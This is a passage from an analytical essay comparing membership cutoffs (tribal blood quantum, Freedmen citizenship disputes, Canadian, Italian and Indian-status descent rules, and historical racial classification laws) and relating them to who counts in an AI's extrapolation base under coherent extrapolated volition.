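In July 2022 the Minnesota Chippewa Tribe asked its members in an advisory vote whether to remove the quarter-blood requirement. MPR News reported that 64 percent of nearly 7,800 ballots favored removing it, and that 57 percent favored letting each band set its own rules. Native News Online's *Minnesota Chippewa Tribe votes to remove blood quantum from enrollment requirements* gives a lower count of 7,470 voters. About 32,500 people could vote, according to Star Tribune's *Minnesota Chippewa Tribe citizens vote to remove blood requirement for membership* (2022), so fewer than a quarter did.

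The tribe's leaders then tried a smaller reform, asking in about mid-2023 for a federally run election on counting ancestry from all Chippewa tribes. In the Minnesota Chippewa Tribe's *Tribal Executive Committee Special Meeting* (2024), Leonard Fineday of the Leech Lake band complained that the Bureau of Indian Affairs had delayed the election for 18 months. His band had found a way around the delay. The constitution required "Minnesota Chippewa Indian blood", while the tribe's enrollment ordinance required "Minnesota Chippewa Tribe Indian blood". By deleting "Tribe" from the ordinance, the leaders could let bands count Red Lake ancestry without amending the constitution.

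At the same meeting, April McCormick of Grand Portage said the enrollment software did not track Red Lake ancestry, so nobody could estimate how many people the change would help. Tara Geshick of Bois Forte said the leaders had not considered surrogacy or IVF. In those cases, people may disagree about who the parents are, and therefore about whose fractions to average.

The leaders passed the change by nine votes to two in January 2025, according to the Minnesota Chippewa Tribe's *Tribal Executive Committee Regular Meeting* (2025). The change lets each band decide whether to count ancestry from any Chippewa tribe in Minnesota, but it keeps the quarter-blood minimum. Judging by the projection, this will help some families but won't stop the decline. Even when the projection counted ancestry from every Chippewa tribe in the United States and Canada, the tribe had at most half its 2013 membership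 by 2098.

### Why some nations keep the fraction

Opponents of blood quantum see it as a colonial device for legally eliminating tribal nations. The federal government has obligations to tribes, and a rule that reduces the number of people who count as Indian could eventually end those obligations. Cathy Chavers, who chaired the Bois Forte band, called blood quantum "a way of eradicating and dividing us". One member told the Minnesota researchers it was a form of "generational genocide".

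Blood quantum is also both underinclusive and overinclusive as a proxy for culture. It often excludes people who take part in the life of the tribe. Josie Passes, a Crow senator, described children on the reservation who speak the language, sing and dance but do not have enough Crow blood to enroll. Someone with the required fraction can enroll even if they grew up far away and have no interest in the tribe.

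Defenders of blood quantum rules have practical reasons. Some bands divide part of their casino revenue equally among members, so doubling the membership would halve each payment unless revenue grew. Housing and other services are already scarce. In Montana, Senator Darwin Spotted Sr. doubted that federal funding would rise with enrollment. A small nation may also reasonably fear that many distant descendants could outvote the people who live there. In the Minnesota survey, 73 members wanted a lower minimum and 39 favored lineal descent or something similar, but 41 wanted to keep the existing rule.

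A test of culture would match the purpose better than a fraction, but officials would have to judge how Crow or Chippewa each family was. In a small community, where officials may be relatives or rivals of the applicants, this could be worse than a rough rule. The best argument for blood quantum is therefore that it limits membership without such judgments. However, only people the rule has already admitted can vote on it, and some of them would lose money if it changed. The people it excludes have no vote. Beings left off the initial list of those whose wishes count in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would be in the same position.

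The Crow legislature considered an unusual compromise in October 2026. Chairman Frank White Clay proposed to keep the one-quarter minimum but count each of the tribe's more than 14,000 living members as 100 percent Crow. This would in effect have created a new base roll. Even if everyone married outsiders, the grandchildren of today's members could enroll, but the great-grandchildren could not. Senator Velma Pickett, who preferred lineal descent, said the bill "only extends the expiration date". Another senator wanted the tribe to correct errors in its existing rolls first. The legislature rejected the bill by ten votes to seven.

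### *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*

The leading case on who decides tribal membership concerned a rule based on sex rather than blood quantum. Julia Martinez, a member of Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico, married a Navajo man. Their children grew up at the Pueblo and spoke its language. Under a 1939 ordinance, the Pueblo admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. Martinez's children could not vote there or inherit her home, and they had no right to stay after her death. A blood quantum rule would at least have treated them the same as the children of a Santa Clara man and a Navajo woman, since both would have a Santa Clara blood quantum of one half.

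Martinez and one of her daughters sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which forbids tribal governments to deny people equal protection of the laws. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear the case. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the Act let federal courts review only whether a tribe was detaining someone unlawfully, and that Congress had left other claims to the tribes. He described a tribe's right to define its membership as central to its existence as an independent political community.

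The Court decided only that federal judges were the wrong people to change the ordinance, not that the ordinance was good. This protects tribes from outsiders who might misunderstand their customs or want to weaken the tribes, and after allotment tribes had good reason to fear both. But it left Martinez's children able to appeal only to the government that had excluded them. Justice Byron White dissented for this reason, arguing that Congress was unlikely to have created rights against tribal governments and left those governments to enforce them.

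### The Freedmen

*Santa Clara* did not settle what happens when a tribe has promised membership by treaty. Some of the five nations in Indian Territory had sided with the Confederacy in the Civil War. In 1866 treaties, the Cherokee, Muscogee and Seminole nations agreed to free the people they had enslaved and give them and their descendants the rights of citizens.

The Cherokee Nation has no minimum blood quantum. It admits descendants of people on the Dawes Rolls, but there was a dispute over which rolls counted. In the 1980s it began requiring proof of descent from someone on the "by blood" roll, which shut out most Freedmen descendants. In 2006 the nation's highest court held that Freedmen descendants were citizens, but the following year about 77 percent of voters approved a constitutional amendment to exclude them.

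A federal judge ruled in 2017 that the treaty gave Freedmen descendants the same right to citizenship as other Cherokees. The nation could still set its own membership rules, but it had to apply them evenly to both groups. In 2021 the Cherokee Nation Supreme Court confirmed that Freedmen descendants had full citizenship rights and struck the words "by blood" from the nation's laws. Pablo's *Muscogee Nation Freedmen case continues in federal court* reports that the Seminole Nation also enrolls Freedmen descendants but gives them only limited membership.

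The Muscogee (Creek) Nation also has no minimum fraction, but its 1979 constitution limited citizenship to descendants of people on the "by blood" roll. Someone with very little Muscogee ancestry could therefore be a citizen, while someone with much more could not if the Dawes clerks had put the relevant ancestor on the Freedmen roll. WTOP News' *Black members of Oklahoma Native American tribe file federal lawsuit* (2026) describes how this rule affected Rhonda Grayson and Jeffrey Kennedy, whose applications the citizenship board rejected in 2019.

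In July 2025 the Muscogee Nation Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the plaintiffs. It held that the "by blood" limit violated the 1866 treaty and ordered the board to accept future applicants who could trace an ancestor to either roll. A month later Principal Chief David Hill paused issuing citizenship cards to Freedmen descendants, saying that the tribe first had to update its laws. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Damario Solomon-Simmons, estimates that about 100,000 people could benefit, roughly the number of citizens the nation already has.

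The nation's legislators sided with Hill. In April 2026 they passed a resolution of no confidence in the five justices, accusing them of amending the constitution without a vote of the people. Law360's *Creek Freedmen Sue Tribe To Enforce Citizenship Ruling* (2026) reports that in May the justices refused to hold the board or the executive branch in contempt, because both were taking steps to comply, though slowly. Grayson and Kennedy sued in federal court in July, exactly a year after their victory.

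Hill asked the federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the nation is immune and that only a constitutional amendment and new legislation can make Freedmen descendants citizens. According to Law360's *Creek Freedmen Say Chief Can't Defy Citizenship Ruling* (2026), Grayson and Kennedy reply that they seek an order against particular officials and that the treaty already makes them citizens under federal law.

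Both sides say they are defending the nation's sovereignty. Hill argues that a sovereign people should decide its own membership by voting, and federal pressure on earlier membership rules gives that argument some force. But *Santa Clara* left such disputes to tribal institutions, and the nation's own highest court has decided this one against him. Solomon-Simmons argues that if the nation ignores one article of its treaty, Oklahoma or the United States can more easily ignore the others. In late November 2026 the case was still before the federal court, and he hoped for an answer before the 2027 tribal elections.

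## Citizenship and status by generations of descent

Many countries give citizenship to a child born abroad if one parent is a citizen. Without a limit, someone whose great-great-grandfather emigrated may be a citizen of a country that nobody in the family has visited since. Legislators have often responded by recognizing claims only for a set number of generations after a starting point, such as an ancestor born in the country.

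If every descendant has children with a foreigner, a two-generation limit has the same effect as a one-quarter blood quantum rule. Under both rules, an emigrant's grandchildren qualify but the great-grandchildren do not.

Officials can apply a generational limit using birth certificates, without calculating anyone's blood quantum. The number of generations is a rough proxy for a person's tie to the country, which usually weakens over time. For example, one emigrant's grandson may have spent every summer there with his grandparents, while another emigrant's daughter has never visited.

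### Canada: from one generation to 1,095 days

From April 17, 2009, Canada limited citizenship by descent to the first generation born abroad, according to the Government of Canada's *Interim measure for citizenship applications affected by the first-generation limit*. If a woman born in Toronto had a son in Madrid, he was a citizen, but a daughter he later had in Madrid with a foreigner was not. The limit exempted some families of people serving the government abroad.

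Twenty-three people from seven families challenged the limit in *Bjorkquist v. Attorney General of Canada*. Law Times' *Lost Canadians ruling 'a landmark case on sex discrimination,' says lawyer* reports their argument that the limit gave Canadians born abroad a second-class citizenship. If a woman born in Paris grew up in Toronto, spent nearly all her life there, and gave birth while working in Tokyo, her child would not automatically be Canadian, but the child of a colleague born in Toronto would be.

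In December 2023, Justice Jasmine Akbarali of the Ontario Superior Court struck down the limit. *Can first generation Canadians born abroad pass on derivative citizenship?* (Lee, 2024) explains that the limit violated the mobility and equality rights in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Akbarali also found that the limit was harder on women. Almost anyone born in Canada is a citizen, so a pregnant woman could avoid the limit by flying home to give birth, but she might have to leave her job and her doctor.

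The government did not appeal, saying that the limit had "unacceptable consequences" for some families (Government of Canada's *SOCI* (2024)). Akbarali had suspended her ruling to give Parliament time to write a new law. Parliament could have raised the limit to two generations, but then the next generation would have had the same complaint.

Canada's Parliament adopted a connection test. Under the Government of Canada's *Bill C-3* (2025), a Canadian parent born abroad can pass citizenship to a child born abroad if the parent spent at least 1,095 days (three years) in Canada before the birth. Those days can be spread over the parent's life. Immigrants applying for citizenship need the same number of days but must accumulate them within five years.

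The test applies only to children born on or after December 15, 2025. Mondaq's *Bill C-3 Restores Canadian Citizenship to Lost Canadians* explains that people born abroad before then to a Canadian parent who was also born abroad are now citizens from birth, however little time the parent spent in Canada. The table shows the effect on an invented family in which the other parent is always a foreigner.

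| Person | Born | Under the 2009 limit | Under the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Toronto, 1955 | Citizen | Citizen |
| Ben, Anna's son | Madrid, 1985 | Citizen | Citizen |
| Clara, Ben's daughter | Madrid, 2012 | Not a citizen | Citizen |
| David, Ben's son | Madrid, March 2026 | Not a citizen | Citizen if Ben had spent 1,095 days in Canada |

Suppose Ben studied in Montreal for four years but went home every summer, so he spent about 240 days a year in Canada. His total is 960 days, 135 too few, so David is not a citizen, although his sister is. If Ben had stayed in Montreal for two of those summers, David would also be a citizen.

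The new test doesn't limit the number of generations. If Clara lives in Canada for three years, she can pass citizenship to a child born abroad, and that child can later do the same. This is a better proxy than a count of generations because it comes closer to measuring a real tie to Canada, and because people can act to meet it, while they can't change where they were born.

Birthplace still matters under the new law, however. Someone who was born in Canada and left a week later can pass citizenship to a child born abroad, while Ben cannot, even after spending 960 days there. Some of the complaint about second-class citizenship therefore still applies.

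A similar test could apply if each generation of our descendants differed slightly more from us than the last. An AI's designers could require a continuing tie to humanity instead of choosing a last human generation, but they would have to decide what counted as a tie.

### Two categories of Indian status

Canada's Indian Act has a stricter rule for registering First Nations people. Registered people have Indian status, which gives them access to certain federal health and education benefits. Parliament sets the rules for status, although many First Nations have their own rules for community membership. American tribes, by contrast, generally decide for themselves who belongs.

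Before 1985, a man with status under Canada's Indian Act generally passed it to his children even if their mother did not have it, while a woman lost her status if she married a man without it. Parliament ended this difference in 1985 but created two categories of status, named after subsections 6(1) and 6(2) of the Act. First Peoples Law's *Bill S-2* (2026) explains that people registered under 6(1) automatically pass status to their children. People registered under 6(2) can do so only if the other parent also has status.

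| One parent | Other parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| 6(1) | 6(1) or 6(2) | 6(1) |
| 6(2) | 6(2) | 6(1) |
| 6(1) | No status | 6(2) |
| 6(2) | No status | No status |

Suppose Rose has 6(1) status and has a son, Sam, with a man who has no status. Sam is registered under 6(2). If Sam has a daughter, Tina, with a woman who has no status, Tina cannot be registered. This rule is called the "second-generation cutoff" because status ends after two generations in a row have children with people who lack it.

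However, if Tina's mother also has 6(2) status, Tina is registered under 6(1). She can then pass status to her children whoever the other parent is, which neither of her own parents could do. This cannot happen under blood quantum, because a child's fraction can never be higher than both parents' fractions.

This oddity arises because a child with two status parents goes into 6(1), whatever category the parents are in. People with similar ancestry can therefore end up in different categories. If each of Tina's 6(2) parents has one parent with status, two of her four grandparents have it. Her friend Uma also has two grandparents with status, but both are on her mother's side and her father has no status. So Uma is in 6(2), and her children will have status only if their father does.

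The cutoff can also affect whom people choose to have children with. Depending on Sam's choice of partner, his daughter will have either full power to pass on status or no status at all.

### The attempt to end the cutoff

Bill S-2 was narrower when it was introduced in the Canadian Senate. According to paNOW's *Opposition parties back changes to status rules in Indian Act* (2026), it would have restored status to about 3,500 people whose ancestors had to give it up before 1985 to gain rights such as voting in federal elections.

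Senators amended the bill to end the second-generation cutoff, so that one parent with status would always be enough for a child to qualify. One senator said in a speech published by the Senate of Canada that 47 witnesses had asked for this change. By February 2026, all four opposition parties in the House of Commons supported it.

The minister responsible, Mandy Gull-Masty, who is a First Nations woman, agreed that the status rules cause harm. But she wanted a solution with wider agreement among First Nations, and said the original 3,500 people could not wait for it (The Canadian Press, 2026). The Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs refused to support "yet another consultation process" after decades of studies and court cases (MBC Radio).

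The Senate witnesses largely agreed about what should replace the cutoff, which weakens the case for consulting First Nations further. The government may also be worried about cost. Under a one-parent rule, status could pass down through any number of generations, so the number of people entitled to benefits could keep growing. Refdesk's *Bill S-2 Stalled as House Rises for Summer* describes the 1985 cutoff as a compromise between equality and the cost of registering more people.

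In mid-June 2026 the NDP (2026), an opposition party, was still urging a House committee to pass the bill. Refdesk reports that it stalled when the House rose for the summer. Even if the bill becomes law, the cutoff will not end for another twelve months. Indigenous Services Canada's *Bill S-2, An Act to amend the Indian Act (new registration entitlements)* warns people affected by the cutoff that officials may reject their applications in the meantime, though they can apply again if the law changes.

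### Italy ends unlimited descent

Italy had no generational limit on citizenship by descent until 2025. In *Sentenza 63/2026*, Italy's Constitutional Court traced the absence of a limit to the civil code of 1865. Only about 2 percent of the population could vote then, so citizenship rarely brought political power.

Between 1876 and 1925 more than 16 million Italians emigrated, over half of them to the Americas. Countries there generally gave citizenship to anyone born on their soil, and many emigrants' children therefore had two citizenships. In 1912 Italian legislators considered making such people lose their Italian citizenship as adults unless they asked to keep it, but decided to let them keep it unless they renounced it. People who did not know they were citizens rarely renounced, so citizenship kept passing to new generations. Later court rulings also let women pass citizenship to their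 children.

By 2025 Italy's government estimated that more than 60 million people abroad had Italian ancestors, about as many as lived in Italy. Most had never asked Italy to recognize them as citizens. The number of citizens living abroad rose from about 4.5 million in 2013 to 6.4 million in 2024, and about 4.5 million of those had been born abroad. Pending court cases over citizenship rose from 23,654 in 2022 to 61,628 in 2024.

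The government gave several reasons for a limit. Consulates and courts could not keep up with the claims. Some new citizens had no tie to Italy but could use its passport to live anywhere in the European Union. They could also vote in Italian elections and affect referendums even by not voting, because a referendum to repeal a law fails unless at least half of all eligible voters take part.

A decree took effect on March 28, 2025, and Parliament made it permanent that May with some changes. Someone born abroad who has another citizenship now counts as Italian by descent only if they meet one of these conditions:

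- They applied for recognition, or went to court, by 11:59 p.m. Rome time on March 27, 2025, or by then had an appointment to apply.
- A parent or grandparent has only Italian citizenship, or had only Italian citizenship at death.
- A parent lived in Italy for two years in a row after becoming a citizen and before the child's birth.

The second condition is the new generational limit, which depends on whether the ancestor holds another citizenship as well as on the number of generations. Suppose two brothers, Carlo and Pietro, moved from Genoa to Toronto in 1970. Carlo never became Canadian. Pietro did in 1995 and kept his Italian citizenship, as Italian law by then allowed. Each has a grandchild born in Toronto in 2005 who never applied for recognition of Italian citizenship and whose parents have always lived in Canada and have two citizenships. Carlo's grandchild is Italian, but Pietro's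 is not, even if that grandchild visits Italy every year.

### "Never acquired"

The law applies to people born before it existed. It treats them as never having acquired citizenship, rather than explicitly revoking it.

Eight Venezuelans descended from a man born in Turin in 1837 challenged this in a court there. The man had emigrated to Venezuela, and in 2023 a Rome court had recognized other descendants of his as Italian. The eight filed their claim on March 28, 2025, one day after the deadline.

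The Turin judge thought the law implicitly revoked a citizenship that people had held since birth. He objected that it gave no warning and drew an arbitrary line between people who filed on March 27 and those who filed the next day. In his view, legislators could have applied the new rules only to future births or given everyone a reasonable time to apply.

The government replied that a law covering only future births would leave tens of millions of potential claims untouched. It said that announcing a deadline in advance would have been even worse, because it would have encouraged huge numbers of people to apply at once.

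In a ruling published in April 2026, the Constitutional Court upheld the law. The judges agreed that the law was retroactive, but said it prevented people from acquiring citizenship in the first place rather than revoking it. They thought citizens should have a real tie to the country, since they share in its decisions and bear the consequences. Otherwise, people with no such tie could decide an election, and the losing side might feel outsiders had imposed the result.

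The judges weighed this against people's reliance on the old law, which they thought was fairly weak because the new law did not apply to anyone whom Italy had already recognized or who had applied in time. They also noted that other countries had limits, that members of Parliament had proposed some in October 2024, and that Italy had made it easier for descendants to work there and become citizens after two years of residence.

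These signs gave a family in Caracas little warning that its claim would expire at midnight. Still, the judges had a fair point. If the problem was the vast number of existing claims, a law that applied only to future births would have done little to solve it.

The law can also recognize a parent as a citizen but not the child. The Corte costituzionale's *Ordinanza 147/2026* (2026) describes a Brazilian boy whose mother won recognition as an Italian citizen in April 2025. Officials refused to register his birth because, under the new law, he had never been Italian. Legislators have, however, given many parents in her position until May 2029 to claim citizenship for their children.

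### Losing a status and never gaining it

Courts usually give more protection to people who already hold a status than to people who hope to gain one, mainly because people build their lives around the status they have. An Italian nurse working in Spain could lose her job and home if Italy took away her citizenship. A Venezuelan whom Italy has never recognized as a citizen loses the chance to move to Spain, but her daily life stays the same.

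The Court of Justice of the European Union requires member states to offer individual assessment when their laws automatically take away citizenship, and with it citizenship of the EU. In 2023 it considered a Danish law under which some people automatically lost their citizenship at 22. The judges held that these people must have a reasonable time to ask officials to examine what the loss would mean for them.

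The Italian judges thought those cases did not apply. The people affected by the 2025 law had not been officially recognized as citizens, so they had not been using the rights of an Italian or EU citizen, and officials would have no actual consequences to examine. The law also covers only people with another citizenship, so it leaves no one stateless.

The weakness in this reasoning is that Italian citizenship by descent began at birth, and recognition only confirmed it. Italy's highest appeal court had held in 2022 that this citizenship was permanent and that people could prove it at any time. Someone who had never used it lost less than someone who relied on it, but still lost a citizenship they already held.

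*Cittadinanza iure sanguinis e diritto dell’Unione*, an article on the April ruling, criticizes the distinction between recognized and unrecognized citizens, the lack of individual examination, and the lack of a real transition period. The distinction justifies giving unrecognized citizens less protection, but it is a weaker reason for giving them no notice. Legislators could have limited the rush by opening a short window only for people with some other tie to Italy, though officials would then have had to judge those ties.

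The distinction is hardest to defend for people who had started claiming their citizenship but could not get an appointment by the deadline, some of them because consulates were overloaded. The Constitutional Court has not ruled on their position because none of the cases before it raised the question.

A similar distinction appears in the Canadian debate over Indian status. The original Bill S-2 helped people whose ancestors had lost status, but not people who had never had it because of the second-generation cutoff. It is easier to see the injustice in taking status away than in never granting it, even though a child without status today is in much the same position either way.

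In July 2026, less than three months after publishing its first ruling on the 2025 citizenship rules, Italy's Constitutional Court suspended several new challenges and asked the EU court whether EU law allows the rules. The judges wrote that they still believed their ruling followed EU law, but that only the EU court could settle the matter. Marco Mellone, one of the claimants' lawyers, called the referral "a confession that they made a mistake in March", when the judges decided the first case (Buckley, 2026, *The global battle for Italian citizenship rights just got a potential lifeline*). The EU court had not yet answered in early November, according to Legal 500's *Italian Citizenship By Descent And The EU Court* (2026).

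## Racial classification laws: precise lines that were rejected

In the first half of the twentieth century, laws in the United States, Germany and South Africa used ancestry and appearance to decide whom people could marry, where they could live and whether they could be citizens. Some of these laws drew lines as exact as a generational limit on citizenship, and all of them were valid at the time. None is still in force, and hardly anyone now thinks that choosing a better fraction of ancestry would have made them acceptable.

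### Virginia's "no trace" rule

Virginia moved its racial line several times. According to Virginia Places' *The "One-Drop" Rule and Racial Identification By Whites, Blacks, and Native Americans*, a "colored person" in 1887 was anyone with at least one quarter "negro blood", and legislators changed this to one sixteenth in 1910. The 1910 change reclassified people with one Black great-grandparent as "colored".

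The Racial Integrity Act of 1924 went further and barred white people from marrying anyone who was not white, apart from some people of mixed white and American Indian ancestry. It defined a white person as someone with "no trace whatever of any blood other than Caucasian". This cutoff of zero was precise, but nobody could prove that they met it. According to the text on the website Modeling Jim Crow, clerks who doubted that an applicant was white had to withhold the marriage license until they received "satisfactory proof". In practice, this proof could come only from old records and what people said about the family.

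The definition made an exception for people with one sixteenth or less American Indian blood, who counted as white if the rest of their ancestry was white. According to Walter Plecker, the state registrar at the time, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), Virginians wanted to recognize the descendants of Pocahontas and the colonist John Rolfe as "an integral and honored part of the white race". Without the exception, the Act would have made some of the state's most prominent families legally non-white.

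Legislators chose the precise-looking figure of one sixteenth to get a result they already wanted. It was also more than most families descended from Pocahontas needed. If nobody else in the family had Indian ancestry, her great-great-grandchildren would have had one sixteenth, and her descendants living in 1924, three centuries after her death, would have had much less.

The exact fractions also left an overlap and, later, a gap. Under the state code of 1924, reproduced in Encyclopedia Virginia's *Colored Persons and Indians Defined (1924)* (2020), a person with one sixteenth or more Indian blood was an Indian. Someone with exactly one sixteenth was both white and Indian. By 1960 the minimum for an Indian was one quarter, so someone who was one eighth Indian and otherwise white met neither definition.

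Mildred Jeter, who was Black, and Richard Loving, who was white, married in Washington, D.C., in 1958 and returned to Virginia. A judge sentenced them to a year in jail, but suspended the sentence for 25 years on condition that they leave the state and not come back together. They never disputed how Virginia classified them, so the justices had to decide only whether a state could use such a line at all, and not how to treat borderline cases or whether to set the line at one sixteenth.

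Virginia argued that the law was equal because it punished both spouses alike, and that judges should defer to legislators while scientists disagreed about interracial marriage. Holmes had urged much the same deference in *Louisville Gas*. The justices replied that such deference suited laws about things like advertising on trucks, but that a racial classification needed a far stronger justification, and they found none. The Act restricted marriages between white people and others but let members of all other races marry each other, which showed that its purpose was white supremacy. In a footnote, the justices added that they would have struck down the Act even if Virginia had wanted to protect the "integrity" of every race.

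### Two tests of who was white

From 1790, only "free white persons" could become American citizens by naturalization. Congress added people of African birth or descent in 1870, but immigrants from Asia still had to show that they were white.

In *Ozawa v. United States* (1922), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected skin color as a test of whiteness. Takao Ozawa was born in Japan and had lived in the United States for twenty years, and the government conceded that he was well qualified for citizenship. The justices wrote that skin color varies by "imperceptible gradations" and that some white people are darker than some Asians. This is the sorites problem, and they tried to avoid it by equating "white" with "Caucasian", a category used in the racial science of the time.

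The justices admitted that this still left "a zone of more or less debatable ground" but thought Ozawa was clearly outside it and said numerous scientific authorities agreed. But *Ozawa v. United States, Japanese Immigration, and William Elliot Griffis* (2024) describes a prominent American authority on Japan who had argued for decades that the Japanese were white.

Three months later, Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in Punjab, relied on the scientific category. His lawyers cited scholars who classed the people of northern India as Caucasian. A federal court had already granted him citizenship, and the government was suing to cancel it. Justice George Sutherland, who had also written the *Ozawa* opinion, wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Bhagat Singh Thind* (1923). He held that "white persons" were words of common speech, which judges had to interpret according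 to "the understanding of the common man".

Sutherland now had little respect for the science. He noted that experts counted four, five or twenty-nine races, and that one expert put some Polynesians in the Caucasian race, which he said would astonish the average white American. He accepted that a Scandinavian and an Indian might share a remote ancestor, but he thought ordinary people could see that they now belonged to different groups.

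The two opinions are less contradictory than they seem, because *Ozawa* had already referred to what was "popularly known as" the Caucasian race. But the choice of test mattered for Thind, because the scientific category could have admitted him and common opinion would not. Ozawa would have been excluded under common opinion and, on the usual view, under the scientific category too. The justices therefore gave up the scientific category in the case where it could have helped the applicant. Congress did not remove the racial limits on naturalization until 1952.

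### Counting grandparents

In September 1935 the Nazi government restricted full citizenship to people of "German or kindred blood", but it did not define who was Jewish. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Nuremberg Laws* explains that party leaders wanted the laws to cover everyone who was half Jewish. Interior Ministry official Bernhard Lösener proposed covering half-Jews only if they adhered to the religion or had a Jewish spouse. A November decree adopted his proposal. German History in Documents and Images' *The Reich Citizenship Law of September 15, 1935* (1935) includes a translation.

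| Jewish grandparents | Legal category |
|---|---|
| Three or four | Jew |
| Two | Jew if one of four further conditions applied, otherwise *Mischling* (of mixed blood) |
| One | *Mischling* |

A person with two Jewish grandparents counted as a Jew if they:

- belonged to the Jewish religious community when the decree was issued, or joined it later
- were married to a Jew at that time, or married one later
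- were born of a marriage with a Jew that took place after the September laws came into force
- were born outside marriage after July 1936 to a Jewish parent.

Suppose two sisters each had two Jewish grandparents and did not practice Judaism, but only one married a Jewish man. The decree classified her as a Jew, so she could not vote or hold public office, while her sister kept provisional citizenship. Their ancestry was identical, so the classification depended on marriage as well as ancestry.

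The decree counted grandparents as fully Jewish "by race" if they had belonged to the Jewish religious community, whatever their ancestry. A Lutheran woman with no Jewish ancestors who converted when she married in 1870 would therefore count as a racially Jewish grandparent to each of her grandchildren. The rule was easy to apply because officials could check a congregation's records instead of trying to identify race from someone's body. But those records showed religious membership, which the decree treated as evidence of a supposedly biological fact.

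The decree also allowed Hitler to exempt anyone he chose. For everyone else, its clear categories made persecution easier to organize. Jewish civil servants had to retire by the end of the year, and the Nazis later murdered about six million Jews across Europe. The Allies repealed the citizenship law in 1945.

### South Africa's deliberately vague test

South Africa's government wanted every citizen to have one fixed race but chose a vague way of assigning it. Some supporters of apartheid, the system of racial separation that began in 1948, had asked for a test of "blood", or ancestry. Posel explains in *What's in a name* that the law's drafters rejected this because officials had learned from experience that tracing everyone's ancestry precisely would be almost impossible and a waste of money. The drafters relied instead on what people in a community already believed about each other's race.

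The Union of South Africa's *Population Registration Act* (1950) defined a white person as someone who obviously looked white or was generally accepted as white. If the two tests conflicted, acceptance usually prevailed. Someone who looked white but was generally accepted as coloured, the official term for people of mixed ancestry, was coloured, while someone who did not obviously look white could still be white if generally accepted as such. A "native" was someone who was, or was generally accepted as, a member of an African "race or tribe", and everyone else was coloured.

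Census-takers made most of the first decisions in 1951. Posel describes them as usually poorly educated and otherwise unemployed, and the government gave many of the jobs to its white supporters. Each could use whichever test they preferred. One magistrate looked at the skin on the inside of the arm, and others examined hair. Anyone could object to another person's classification by paying a ten-pound deposit, which the state refunded if the objection succeeded.

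Under apartheid, race determined where people could live, work and go to school, and different laws could put the same person in different groups. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) gives the example of a boy with an Indian father and an African mother. He might grow up in an Indian area, then receive an identity card at sixteen that classed him as African and have to leave his parents.

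Legislators later tightened the definitions. By 1972 a person who looked white and was generally accepted as white could still fail to qualify if one parent was officially coloured, according to Salient's *Race and Colour* (1972). But officials could also change a person's race. Time reported that in one year in the 1980s, 506 coloured people became white, nine white people became coloured and 40 coloured people became black. The jazz musician Vic Wilkinson had changed racial classification five times by the age of fifty, partly because he married women of different races. The Act lasted until 1991, according to *Population Registration Act, No. 30*.

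### What made these lines unjust

If the naturalization law was meant to select people who would make good citizens, race was a bad proxy, because officials could learn nothing about that from whether someone was white. This doesn't explain what was wrong with Virginia's Act, because its legislators cared about ancestry itself. With a perfect genetic test, clerks would have made fewer mistakes by the Act's own standard and stopped more couples from marrying. Many Native American tribes also use fractions of ancestry to define their own membership, which may be unwise but is not the same kind of wrong.

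A better explanation is that Virginia, Nazi Germany and South Africa all classified people in order to keep one group above the others. This explains why moving the line would not have made the laws fair, and why South Africa's vague standard was no better than Virginia's exact one. That purpose also distinguishes South Africa's population register from ordinary ones. Hansard's *House of Assembly* (1986) records a South African politician defending the register on the ground that Canada, France and Sweden had registers too. He was right that a register can be an ordinary administrative tool, but the injustice came from recording people's race in order to decide what rights they had.

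However, governments can hide a bad purpose. South Africa's government called apartheid "separate development", and Sutherland denied that his reading of "white" implied any inferiority. The pattern of a law's restrictions is often better evidence of its purpose than what its defenders claim. Under the earlier formula for placing a line, for example, Virginia's zero cutoff makes sense only if wrongly excluding someone does almost no harm, or if wrongly admitting someone is a disaster. Legislators gave almost no weight to what people lost by being classed as colored.

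Who drew the lines may not fully explain what was wrong with these laws. Virginia kept most Black citizens from voting in 1924, white voters overwhelmingly controlled South Africa's Parliament, and the German decree came from a dictatorship. But children cannot vote on the voting age and foreigners cannot vote on immigration law, and that alone does not make those laws wrong. Even in a fair vote, Virginia's white majority could still have passed the Virginia Act, and it would still have been wrong.

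The objection is stronger when the people drawing the line govern those they exclude. Black Virginians, German Jews and black South Africans had to obey the governments that excluded them. *Thind* shows a related danger in relying on common understanding. The "common man" whose opinion counted was in effect someone already accepted as white, so white people's prejudices could decide who else belonged.

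A racial line is worse when people cannot cross it, but that does not explain why these lines were wrong. Ozawa could not become white under the law, even after twenty years in America. In Germany, a person with two Jewish grandparents could be classified as a Jew for marrying one, but could not escape the classification by leaving the religious community after the decree. South Africa let people change their classification, and the system was still unjust. Each successful application showed only that officials had put one person in the wrong group, and everyone left in that group had the same few rights as before.

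## Cutoffs proposed for the humanity an AI would serve

An AI that follows the wishes of humanity needs a list of its members or a rule for deciding who belongs. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) notes that proposals for such an AI often leave the group unspecified. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which an AI does what people would agree they want after long reflection, does specify the group. Its extrapolation base, meaning the people whose wishes are extrapolated, is every human now alive.

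### Why start with the living?

Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment about al-Qaeda to defend counting everyone. He imagines terrorists who are skilled enough to build a very powerful AI and humble enough to fear they are wrong about morality. To find a safeguard, they ask what advice they would give an American atheist who was building such an AI. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would ignore it. They need advice that he would also want them to follow, so they would tell him to count the whole world's wishes, and they do the same.

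This is a good argument against a base limited to one nation, religion or company, because each side fears what the other would build. Nobody fears what a chimpanzee or a newborn would build, so the argument gives no reason to include either in the base.

Arbital's later article considers several larger bases and rejects them. It gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals:

- Designers may be wrong to think animals' wishes should count. If they are right, people's extrapolated wishes will add the animals anyway.
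- The extrapolated wishes of animals may be strange and harmful.
- People disagree about animals, so it is fair to ask those who care about them to spend some of their own influence on protecting them.

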